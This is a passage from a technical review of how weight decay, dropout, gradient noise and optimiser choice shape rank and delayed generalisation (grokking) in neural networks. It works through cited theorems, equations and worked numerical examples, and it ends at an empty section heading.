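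Proofs of stepwise learning cover few nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* lists results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) stresses that the behaviour is specific to small initial weights. It also cites a 2022 proof that training from small initial weights converges to the smallest-norm parameters that fit the data. Small initial weights can thus lead to a solution that very weak decay would also favour.

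Ordinary networks start far from these conditions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examined image classifiers, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. Large singular values grew faster than small ones, as the linear theory predicts, but the singular directions of neighbouring layers were not aligned at the start and became only weakly aligned later. The linear equations may describe the right tendency, but they do not explain what causes it in these networks.

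### Margins, dropout and gradient noise

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Balzano and colleagues present a theorem for networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. If the training steps are small enough, the direction approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every example a margin of at least 1. For a linear network with two factors, this again favours a product with a small nuclear norm. Cross-entropy can therefore favour low rank even when λ is zero.

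The stationary point may not be the best solution, and training can approach it extremely slowly. For a single weight w with loss e^(−w), starting from zero, gradient descent in small steps gives w = ln(1 + t). The weight is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. A second weight that receives no gradient keeps its original size, so its size relative to w only halves over that thousandfold increase in time.

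Dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, acts more like weight decay. For a two-layer linear network with squared error and enough hidden units, Balzano and colleagues show that dropout is equivalent to adding a penalty of (1 − μ)/μ times the squared nuclear norm of the network's outputs, where μ is the probability that each unit stays on. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a dropout rate of 10 per cent, targets of 3, 1 and 0.2 become about 2.64, 0.64 and 0. Dropout can therefore remove a direction that the network has already learnt. In experiments outside the theorem's assumptions, including one on a deep image classifier, higher dropout rates also gave activations of lower rank, but those experiments did not measure the rank of the weights.

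Gradient noise can shrink directions too. Suppose the network can fit the data without the pair of weights a, b, but errors in the labels add random noise ξ, with mean zero and variance v, to the gradient with respect to ab. Each step then multiplies a + b by (1 − ηξ) and a − b by (1 + ηξ). These multipliers average 1, but multiplying by them repeatedly shrinks the typical value. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent. Over many steps, the noise has the same effect on typical size as weight decay with λ = ηv/2. For η = 0.01 and v = 1, the weights typically shrink by a factor of e about every 20,000 steps, so training tends towards a simpler subnetwork without the pair. If the noise comes only from sampling small batches, however, it disappears once the network fits every example exactly.

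Jacobs and Burkholz studied a different effect of noise, in the optimiser Muon. Muon replaces every non-zero singular value of the gradient with 1, which removes the advantage of strong directions. With full batches, each singular value of a two-layer product then obeys dσ/dt = √σ until it reaches its target. Singular values with targets of 0.2, 1 and 3 reach them at times of about 0.8, 1.9 and 3.4, so the weakest direction finishes first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives the same rule, with a learning time proportional to √s for a target s.

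Noise partly restores the usual order, in which strong directions grow faster. If a gradient of 0.1 has added noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of the noisy gradient averages about 0.08, while a gradient of 0.2 gives about 0.16. In a vision transformer, Jacobs and Burkholz found that the effective rank of the query–key product rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batch size to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, a fourfold increase in batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent at a fixed learning rate. The language models all trained on the same amount of text, so larger batches also meant fewer steps, and noise may not explain the whole difference.

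### Grokking without weight decay

Mehendale and Chopra's single-hidden-layer network grokked without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that a much simpler model can too. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be 1 or −1, a core feature equal to εy, and d nuisance features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. The core feature always reveals the label, but the signal is weak when ε is small.

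The model multiplies the core feature by uv and adds a sum of the nuisance features weighted by w. Training minimises the squared error, with an optional penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The weights u and v start equal. With θ defined as εuv, the core feature contributes θy to the prediction, and the nuisance features contribute random error on new examples. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio θ/‖w‖.

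When d is slightly below the number of training examples n, the nuisance weights quickly exploit chance correlations with the labels. They cannot fit the labels exactly, and the small remaining error drives the core contribution:

dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ).

This is the same kind of growth as for singular values, slowed by a small ε and by d being close to n. As θ approaches 1, the nuisance weights are no longer needed to fit the data, and the gradient shrinks them without weight decay.

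One setting that Gning and Dohmatob tested has n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01. If θ starts at 0.1, their theory predicts that training accuracy passes 99.9 per cent in a time that does not depend on ε. Test accuracy is still about 51 per cent at that point and reaches 95 per cent only at about t = 1,900. Halving ε doubles this delay, while a smaller starting θ lengthens it only logarithmically.

Weight decay makes θ level off at 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)) instead of 1. In this setting, 95 per cent test accuracy requires θ to exceed 0.83, so λ must be below about 0.00017. Setting λ to 0.0001 extends the predicted delay to about 2,500, and with λ = 0.001 the model never reached the target. When d was 395 and the signal was very weak, even λ = 0.00001 prevented grokking. By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a stronger L2 penalty reliably made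 grokking happen sooner.

The difference comes from the size of the generalising solution. With ε = 0.01, θ = 1 requires uv = 100, so u² + v² is at least 200. The solution that relies only on nuisance features has a squared norm of about 9. Grokking here therefore means moving to larger weights, which weight decay opposes. The model is also still fitting its data when training accuracy is nearly perfect, with a mean squared error of about 0.08. This fits Shirodkar's accumulation phase better than his compression phase.

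The result depends on d being smaller than n. If d is larger, the nuisance features can fit every label exactly, so the error that drives θ disappears. Gning and Dohmatob show that test accuracy then ends at chance. The model also receives the useful feature as an input, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its own.

### Where weight decay is still necessary

Grokking requires weight decay only for some losses and starting weights. The clearest case is linear regression with squared error and more weights than training examples. Each gradient is then a combination of the training inputs, so gradient steps never change the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all of those inputs. That part has no effect on the training error but adds error on new inputs, and only decay removes it. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that gradient descent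 with decay overfits first and generalises much later in this setting. They also show that different training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. If the weights start at zero, there is no perpendicular part for decay to remove.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the grokking delay for linear models trained with momentum. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to the decay time multiplied by one minus the momentum coefficient, so a momentum of 0.9 cuts the delay to a tenth of its value without momentum. The delay grows without limit as the weight decay coefficient λ approaches zero. Kim also found this scaling in a network trained on modular addition, which suggests the same mechanism can operate outside linear models.

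With squared error, weight decay is also necessary to reduce the rank of a network that has fitted its data exactly with more directions than it needs. The gradient is then zero for every example, so plain gradient descent stops. With cross-entropy, the gradient never quite reaches zero, and decay may only speed up a reduction in rank that would otherwise take impractically long.

Experiments on nonlinear networks usually cannot show whether a change would never happen or would just take longer than the run. Yunis trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and a 12-layer network on handwritten digits, and neither grokking nor low-rank weights appeared without enough decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) likewise reports that networks with too little decay fitted their training data but kept a low test accuracy. However,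 when Yunis used more of the data (90 per cent) and no decay, generalisation still coincided with a fall in effective rank.

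## What has been shown about rank in nonlinear networks trained with weight decay?

In experiments on nonlinear networks, stronger weight decay usually produces lower-rank weight matrices. Several proofs cover nonlinear networks, but their bounds are mostly too loose to rule out a full-rank matrix at the settings engineers use.

### What a stationary point implies

Training with an L2 penalty can settle only where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. For a weight matrix W, this means

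W = −(1/λ)∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the unpenalised loss L with respect to W. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a matrix δhᵀ to this gradient. The vector h holds the layer's inputs for that example, and δ holds the rates at which the example's loss rises with each of the layer's outputs. A column times a row has rank one, so with n training examples W is a sum of n rank-one terms:

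W = −(1/(λn)) Σ δᵢhᵢᵀ.

The rank of W therefore cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the layer's inputs span. If the inputs are 1,000-dimensional vectors that all lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, W has rank at most 20. Without decay, W would keep its random starting values in the other 980 directions.

An example that the network fits perfectly has δ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. If the network fitted every example perfectly, W would be zero, so some error must remain when W is not zero. In the model y = abx, the penalised solution is ab = s − λ, which leaves an error of λ.

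On its own, the condition limits rank very little when the dataset is large, because n is usually much greater than the width of a layer and the inputs may span every dimension. It also fails for AdamW, which settles where λw = −m/(√v + ε) for each weight. Dividing each entry of a matrix by its own √v generally destroys low rank.

### Equal norms and a bound on stable rank

In *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) work out what the condition implies for single-output networks that sort inputs into two classes, using the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes). The condition gives what they call alignment, meaning that the vector of all the network's weights points exactly opposite to the gradient of the unpenalised loss.

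In a deep linear network, the map from each layer to the output is the same for every example, so the vectors δᵢ are all multiples of one vector. The sum then reduces to a single column times a single row, and every weight matrix has rank one. This is not very surprising, because the product of all the layers is a single row of weights and cannot have a higher rank. The argument does not hold for ReLU networks, because each example activates a different set of units and the δᵢ can therefore point in many directions.

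A result about norms does survive in ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output f by the same number. It follows that if we multiply each weight in a layer by the output's sensitivity to it and add up the results, we get f. Applying this to the stationarity condition gives, for layer k,

λ‖W_k‖² = −(1/n) Σ ℓ′(yᵢfᵢ)yᵢfᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label (1 or −1) and ℓ′ is the slope of the logistic loss. The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so all layers have the same sum of squared weights. This is the counterpart of |a| = |b| in y = abx.

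For rank, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori use the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value, ‖W‖₂, to its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖. The ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 1/√r for a matrix with r equal singular values. (They call its inverse the stable rank. Under the more common definition, the stable rank is the square of that inverse.) For a ReLU network with K layers and inputs of length at most 1, they prove that at any non-zero stationary point

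average of ‖W_k‖₂/‖W_k‖ over the layers ≥ √λ · L^(−1/4 − 1/(2K)).

With three layers and λ and L both at 0.01, the bound is 0.68. The output layer is a single row, whose ratio is always 1, so the ratios of the two hidden matrices must average at least 0.52. If they are equal, each matrix has a stable rank of at most about 3.7 under the common definition. With λ = 0.0001 and the same loss, the bound is 0.068. The output layer alone contributes 1/3 to the average, already more than the bound, so the theorem no longer constrains the hidden matrices. At this λ, it constrains them only if the loss is below about 0.0002.

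Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori tested the trend on 1,000 random inputs, with labels that followed a rapidly oscillating function. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 units for 5,000 passes through the data. The average ratio rose with λ even when the network misclassified many of the points, so decay can lower rank without the network finding a good solution.

They also measured six published language models, from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to GPT-J, with 6 billion. As the theory predicts, the combined query, key and value matrix had a Frobenius norm similar to those of the two feed-forward matrices, but the attention output matrix did not. In all six models, the ratio ‖W‖/‖W‖₂ was far smaller than the dimension of the matrix, and they present this as evidence of low rank. However, the ratio cannot exceed the square root of the dimension. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix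 in GPT-J, the maximum is 64, and a random matrix of that size has a ratio of about 32. A value far below 4,096 therefore does not show that training or weight decay lowered the rank.

### Adding two trained networks together

Model merging means adding or averaging the weights of separately trained networks to make one network that can do all their tasks. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori explain when adding works. Suppose gradient descent trains the hidden weights W of a two-layer ReLU network on one task, and x is an input from another task. If the inner product of x with each training input is at most ε in size, then after t steps

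‖W(t)x‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ‖W(0)x‖ + ε(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)/λ.

The first term is the response of the random starting weights to x. As in linear regression, only decay can remove it when x is perpendicular to the training inputs. The second term comes from overlap between the tasks. When both terms are small, the network hardly responds to the other task's inputs, and adding its weights to another network's does little harm. But the second term approaches ε/λ. With λ = 0.0001, an overlap of 0.01 allows a response as large as 100, so the guarantee is useful only for inputs that are almost exactly perpendicular to the training inputs.

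In the main experiment, the two tasks had perpendicular inputs. The networks had hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units and trained for 100,000 steps (ten decay times) with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. On each task, the summed network had nearly the same loss as the network trained on that task, and a similar test error. The sum did much worse with too little decay, and it also failed when the two tasks had overlapping inputs with different labels. A version with clothing images, padded with zeros to make the tasks perpendicular, gave the same pattern.

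The stable rank had fallen to a low value by the time merging worked, and Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori attribute merging's success to low rank. Their proof for two-layer networks requires weight decay to erase the starting weights. This is a weaker condition than low rank, since the weight matrix W could still use every dimension that its own task's inputs span.

### How decay forgets old weights

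In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) follow the SGD updates without assuming that training has reached a stationary point. They write μ for the learning rate and leave the factor ½ out of the penalty, so each step shrinks the weights by a fraction 2μλ. Their λ is therefore half the usual one, and the decay time is 1/(2μλ) steps.

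If G(t) is the gradient of the unpenalised loss on the batch at step t, the update is

W(t+1) = (1 − 2μλ)W(t) − μG(t).

Substituting the same formula for W(t), then for W(t−1), and so on for n steps gives

W(T) = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿW(T−n) − μ Σ (1 − 2μλ)^(j−1) G(T−j),

where j runs from 1 to n. The first term is what remains of the old matrix, and it shrinks geometrically as n grows. The second is a sum of recent gradients. Each example's gradient has rank at most m, the number of input vectors to which the layer applies W for that example. For a fully connected layer m is 1, and for a convolutional layer it is the number of image patches. A batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most mB, so the whole sum has rank at most mBn.

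Galanti and colleagues assume that the norm of W settles to the point where the ratio between successive steps approaches 1. The old matrix W(T−n) is then eventually no more than twice as large as W(T). Choosing n = log(2/ε)/(2μλ) reduces its remaining share to at most ε. Late in training, a matrix of rank at most

m·B·log(2/ε)/(2μλ)

therefore approximates W with an error of at most ε times its norm.

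Typical settings for an image classifier are B = 128, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. For a fully connected layer and an error of 1 per cent, log(200) is about 5.3 and 2μλ is 0.0001, so n is about 53,000 steps and the bound is about 6.8 million, far more than the width of any layer. The bound is the number of examples that SGD processes in 5.3 decay times, with each image in a dataset of 50,000 counted about 136 times.

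Because the bound does not depend on the layer's width, it falls below the width once the layer is wide enough. To show this, Galanti and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 10,000 units, using B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For ε = 0.3 the bound is about 7,100. But a random 10,000-by-10,000 matrix also satisfies it, because keeping only the 7,100 largest singular values leaves an error of about 14 per cent of the matrix's Frobenius norm.

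The theorem's useful result is that, as older contributions decay, W becomes a weighted sum of recent gradients, much like the running average that Wang and Aitchison found for AdamW. Whether that sum has low rank depends on how much the gradients share directions, which the theorem does not address. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori raise the same objection, noting that low-rank updates in different directions can add up to a high-rank matrix.

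### Sweeps of learning rate, decay and batch size

The upper bound on rank falls when the learning rate or weight decay increases, or when the batch size decreases. Galanti and colleagues predict that rank itself changes in the same way. But the bound is several million, and a matrix with a few hundred dimensions can have a rank of at most a few hundred, so lowering the bound does not imply any change in rank, and the evidence for the predictions comes from experiments.

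Galanti and colleagues mainly trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained each network for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. The average count fell with a higher learning rate, stronger weight decay or smaller batches. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect. They found similar trends in another convolutional network, a small vision transformer and fully connected networks, and the effect of decay persisted when they added momentum.

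These sweeps agree with the predictions, but some of the extra rank at large batch sizes may simply be left over from the start of training. With the number of epochs fixed, smaller batches give more steps and so more decay. One batch-size sweep used μ = 0.005 and λ = 0.006, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 60, 100 and 200. At those settings, a run with batches of 16 lasts about 12 decay times and a run with batches of 128 lasts about 1.5. After 1.5 decay times, the random starting matrix still contributes 22 per cent of its original size.

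In most layers, the singular values formed a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group hardly depended on the batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. The count of values above the threshold may therefore have dropped mainly because small values fell below it, rather than because the network used fewer strong directions.

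Galanti and colleagues found that networks trained with smaller batches also had somewhat higher test accuracy, but they describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal. Batch size affects much else in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

### A theorem that gives rank one or two

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove a much smaller bound for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. The strict version of their result assumes that at the end of training, the penalised loss has zero gradient with respect to the hidden weight matrix V on every batch of B examples, where B is at least 2 and less than the size of the training set.

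Two batches that differ in one example both have zero gradient, so swapping that example must leave the gradient unchanged. If λ is constant, every example therefore contributes the same rank-one matrix R to the gradient of the unpenalised loss. The average over a batch is also R, so V = −R/λ has rank one. Chen and colleagues also allow the decay coefficient to vary between examples. In that case, subtracting one gradient from the other expresses V as a combination of two rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most two.

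The assumption is so strong that it makes the result almost trivial. Each example's contribution has the form δxᵀ, where x is the input, and two such matrices can be equal and non-zero only if their inputs are parallel. The inputs in an ordinary dataset are not all parallel, so with constant decay R must be zero, and so must V. Chen and colleagues also derive a tighter bound on generalisation error from the strict version, and it has the same problem.

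They acknowledge that zero gradients on every batch are unrealistic, so they also prove an approximate version. If no batch gradient has a norm above ε, then with constant decay V lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix. (The last step of the proof gives 2B + 1 in place of 2B.) They measured gradient norms in a network with 8,192 hidden units that predicted Californian house prices from eight features. With batches of 16, most norms in the last epoch were below 2 and the largest was below 12. For ε = 12 and λ = 1, the guaranteed distance is 384. Under the initialisation they cite, V starts with a norm of about 128, so it is already closer than that to the zero matrix.

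In the experiment, rank changed sharply with λ. The stable rank was close to 1 when λ was 0.1 or 1, and V was almost full rank at smaller values. The table compares these results with the length of each run in decay times, calculated from the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate started at 0.0001 and fell by 5 per cent every 200 epochs.

| λ | Length of run in decay times | Share of starting weights remaining | Result for V (maximum rank 8) |
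|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | 99.7% | almost full rank |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 97% | almost full rank |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 72% | almost full rank |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 4% | stable rank close to 1 |
| 1 | 33 | practically none | stable rank close to 1 |

The rank fell only in the runs that lasted several decay times, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether weaker decay leads to a higher final rank or only needs longer training. The same problem affects the test on handwritten digits, where the stable rank fell from 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1. Batch size had little effect on rank in this study, contrary to what Galanti and colleagues found.

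### One-way jumps in linear networks

Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can jump to a lower rank but never back, though only for linear networks with at least three layers. For each rank r, they define a region of weight settings in which neighbouring layers are nearly balanced, the weights are bounded, and each matrix has rank at most r, up to a small tolerance. From any starting point, the probability that SGD is in this region after T steps is at least (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is on the order of the decay time.

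The proof that SGD can reach the region relies on an unlikely run of draws. In matrix completion, the run occurs when SGD draws known entries from the same r columns for T steps in a row. The other columns then receive no gradient, and decay removes them. In the 2-by-2 experiment in which the rank fell at around step 2,000, the decay time was 25 steps. The chance of drawing from one column 25 times in a row is about 3 in 100 million, so the drop in rank probably had a more common cause. The proof also requires SGD to draw entries independently. Most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch, which can make such long runs impossible.

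Weight decay also sustains the noise in SGD, because some error remains at a penalised minimum, so the gradients from individual entries do not all vanish and SGD keeps moving. More layers made jumps more likely in Wang and Jacot's experiments. On a harder completion problem, none of five three-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

Wang and Jacot expect similar behaviour with other losses but have not proved it for networks with nonlinear layers. Their result conflicts with a common approximation that treats SGD as gradient descent plus Gaussian noise, under which training could always jump back to a higher rank.

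### Measurements across images, speech and language

Yunis made the broadest measurements, training a VGG-16 network to classify CIFAR-10 images, a UNet to generate handwritten digits, an LSTM to transcribe speech and a 12-layer transformer to model text from Wikipedia. The effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell during training. Effective rank is usually defined as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. Yunis instead divides the entropy itself by the rank, so his figures are not comparable with those on the usual definition. Some of the fall may reflect the fast growth of the largest singular values.

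His decay sweep gives clearer evidence about the role of decay. He trained the image classifier by SGD with λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the other three networks by AdamW with λ at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Stronger decay produced lower effective ranks in all four. At the strongest settings, the weights could collapse towards zero, at a level of decay that varied between networks. At the highest learning rate, the decay time with λ = 10 was about 330 steps for the image generator and speech recogniser and about 170 for the language model. For the image classifier with λ = 0.1, it was only about 10 steps, allowing for momentum. The soft-threshold formula for two linear factors predicts a similar collapse when λ exceeds the largest singular value of the target.

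Yunis tested whether the small singular values mattered by removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's. The networks performed almost as well as before, and the difference shrank as weight decay increased. Removing the larger half hurt performance far more. This is better evidence of compression than a fall in effective rank, because it shows that the networks' performance depended little on the directions with smaller singular values.

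The mechanism is less clear, because neighbouring layers were only weakly aligned, unlike in the linear theory. Yunis measured alignment as the average absolute inner product of the ten leading pairs of singular vectors, which equals 1 for a perfect match. Alignment appeared early in training and later became more diffuse. It was strongest in the transformer with the heaviest weight decay. Query and key matrices, whose product the nuclear-norm identity covers, also stood out from other pairs.

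For the other layers, Yunis suggests that decay removes weak directions because they do little to lower the loss, while strong directions lower it enough to offset their penalty. This is plausible, but a squared penalty on a single matrix does not by itself favour low rank, so the explanation also needs to cover how the layers interact.

The data also affect rank. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The middle layers of both networks had a lower effective rank with true labels, even though the VGG network was trained without weight decay. He found a similar difference in the speech recogniser, which could not fit the random labels completely.

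## Why does a network keep changing after it has fitted its data?

Fitting the data fixes a network's outputs on the training examples, but many different settings of the weights usually give the same outputs. Weight decay moves the network through these settings towards smaller weights. This takes much longer than fitting because the speed of this movement is proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ, while the speed at which training corrects errors hardly depends on λ.

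In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) considers a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit that example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights first move to about (0, 2) and then drift along the line of fitting solutions to about (1, 1). Musat writes the weight decay penalty as λ times the sum of squared weights, which is twice the usual penalty. With λ = 0.01, the error in w₁ + w₂ shrinks at a rate of about 4 per unit of time t (steps multiplied by η). The difference w₂ − w₁ shrinks at a rate of 2λ, or 0.02, which is about 200 times slower.

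Kim proves that in linear models generally, if decay is weak and the steps are not too large, every direction in weight space that affects a training output settles faster than every direction that affects none. The late change in test loss comes from directions that affect new examples but not the training examples, such as w₂ − w₁ in Musat's model. A weight on an input that is always zero also shrinks slowly, but this changes no output. Kim also shows that the test loss can rise toward its final value during this slow drift.

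The speed-up from momentum that Kim derives applies only when decay is an L2 penalty, because the penalty's gradient builds up in momentum's running average. Decoupled decay bypasses that average, so its time scale stays at 1/(ηλ) steps.

### Two phases in the limit of weak decay

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, extends this picture to nonlinear models. In very small steps, the weights w follow

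dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the loss without the penalty. The theorem describes what happens as λ approaches zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path with decay converges to the path without it, which leads to some solution that fits the data. If we measure time in units of 1/λ instead, the path starts from that solution, stays among the fitting solutions connected to it, and follows

dw/dτ = −P(w)w, with τ = λt.

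Here P(w) projects a movement onto the directions in which the loss is flat. The network moves in the direction that lowers the norm of its weights fastest while preserving the fit.

The second phase begins at a time proportional to ln(1/λ), but the drift becomes noticeable only much later, at a time of about 1/λ. For λ = 0.001, ln(1/λ) is about 7 and 1/λ is 1,000. However small λ is, training for long enough can therefore lead to a different solution from training without decay.

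The theorem requires a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded when training runs without decay. The second condition rules out cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly. Near the end of the fast phase, the solutions that fit the data must also form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves the surface.

The drift ends where no small movement within the surface lowers the norm to first order, but the norm there may not be the smallest overall. The theorem also does not imply that test loss improves. Xu, Vardi and Safran point this out and prove that it does improve for linear regression.

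Musat independently proves a related result for networks with squared error and at least as many weights as training outputs. If training starts from an exact fit, the penalised loss initially consists only of the penalty. Training never raises the penalised loss, so the loss on the data can never exceed that initial penalty, which goes to zero with λ. This keeps the network close to the solutions that fit the data. Musat also shows that the gradient of the data loss becomes perpendicular to the surface of fitting solutions as the network approaches it. The cosine of the angle between this gradient and any direction along the surface is at most a constant times the distance from the surface. The gradient therefore keeps the network near the surface, while weight decay alone moves it along the surface.

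To test this, Musat trained five small networks on addition modulo 11 and compared their updates with an estimate of the direction that lowers the norm fastest while preserving the fit. The match was closest while the networks were grokking. The test set had only seven pairs of numbers, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the updates than about generalisation.

### The case ab = 1

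In the model y = abx with a true slope of 1, the fitting solutions form the curve ab = 1. Suppose training reaches it at a = 3 and b = 1/3. Decay pulls both weights towards zero, but the curve runs in the direction (a, −b), so one weight can fall only if the other rises. Projecting the pull of decay onto this direction gives

da/dτ = −ra and db/dτ = rb, with r = (a² − b²)/(a² + b²).

The difference a² − b² therefore shrinks as exp(−2λt), starting from 8.89. While ab = 1, the squared norm a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so it falls from 9.11 toward 2. The table uses λ = 0.001 and η = 0.01, which give a decay time of 100,000 steps.

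| Steps | a | b | a² − b² | a² + b² | Remaining error, 1 − ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 8.89 | 9.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 8.87 | 9.09 | 0.0002 |
| 50,000 | 1.88 | 0.53 | 3.27 | 3.83 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 2.33 | 0.0009 |
| 224,000 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.0010 |

Reaching an imbalance of 0.1 takes ln(88.9)/(2ηλ) steps, or about 224,000. Halving η or λ doubles this number. The starting point matters much less. Starting from a = 30 and b = 1/30, where the squared norm is about 100 times larger, it takes about 455,000 steps to reach the same imbalance.

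*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a similar logarithmic law for grokking, in which the delay under SGD is proportional to 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms of the memorising and generalising solutions. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity (finding whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones), 1/λ accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the delay, and 1/η for 92 per cent.

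The curve ab = 1 meets the assumptions of the two-phase theorem because the loss has curvature a² + b² across it, which is always at least 2. If the true slope is 0, the fitting solutions are the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0. The theorem does not apply where they cross, at the origin, because the curvature vanishes there. But weight decay drives this model to the origin, where both weights are zero.

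### Drifting towards low rank

The same difficulty arises in matrix completion, where Boursier and colleagues tested their theory. They generated a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, revealed half of its entries, and trained two 20-by-10 factors from large random weights with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.01. The product fitted the known entries after about 100 steps, but its singular values were large and its error on the hidden entries was high. After about 10,000 steps, all but three singular values began to fall towards zero. By about a million steps, or ten decay times, the product matched the true matrix. One would expect this drift from the nuclear-norm identity.

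The theorem explains why the singular values start to fall, but not how the network reaches low rank. A 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 has 111 degrees of freedom, fewer than the 200 or so known entries. At exactly rank 3, small changes to the factors therefore cannot adjust all the known entries independently, and the fitting solutions need not form a smooth surface. Boursier and colleagues exclude such degenerate points and describe handling them as an open problem. Musat proves that for almost every set of targets, none of the fitting solutions is degenerate. But targets that follow a simple rule can be exceptions, and the entries of the rank-3 matrix here are one.

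Boursier and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a function made of three ReLU units. Their theorem does not cover this network because ReLU is not smooth. The network fitted the points by t = 1 but took until about t = 100,000, or 100 decay times, to reach a function with few kinks that predicted new points much better.

### The error that decay leaves behind

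In the table, b rises because the small remaining error pushes it up more than decay pulls it down. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive this error in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* for a two-layer ReLU network with n training examples. Let y be the list of targets, f the outputs, and e = f − y the residual. The loss is the mean of the squared residuals, without a factor of ½.

The derivation uses the kernel K, an n-by-n matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is 1/n times the sum, over all weights, of output i's sensitivity to the weight multiplied by output j's. The loss gradient changes the residual at the rate −2Ke. Decay shrinks every weight at the rate λ, and doubling all the weights of a two-layer network multiplies its outputs by four, so decay shrinks the outputs at the rate 2λ. Since f = e + y,

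de/dt = −2Ke − 2λ(e + y) = −2(K + λI)e − 2λy.

If K changes slowly, the residual settles where the right-hand side is zero:

e = −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

If the loss includes a factor of ½, λ becomes 2λ in this formula. For y = abx, where K = a² + b², the formula then gives the errors in the table.

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and its eigenvalue κ measures how quickly the network's present features correct an error in that pattern. Weight decay shrinks all patterns at the same rate, so a pattern that the features correct more slowly needs a larger error to offset the decay. For each pattern, the residual is a fraction λ/(κ + λ) of the target. With λ = 0.001, this fraction is 0.01 per cent when κ is 10, 1 per cent when κ is 0.1, and half when κ is 0.001.

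After fitting, the gradient that this residual produces is about as strong as decay, and over a time of 1/λ it can change the features substantially. Musat makes the effect explicit for a two-layer network whose second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the data. The total penalty is then

λ‖W₁‖² + λTr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y),

where W₁ contains the first-layer weights, H the hidden units' outputs on the training examples, and Y the targets. The second term is the penalty on the second layer. It is large when the targets depend on patterns that the hidden units produce only weakly, so a network can lower its norm by improving its features as well as by shrinking them.

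Musat simulated a first layer moving down this penalty on addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70 per cent of the pairs for training. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps, or half a decay time, and became perfect after about 2,000. Since the training loss was exactly zero throughout, the drift alone was enough to produce delayed generalisation in this network.

### Neurons that turn to shared directions

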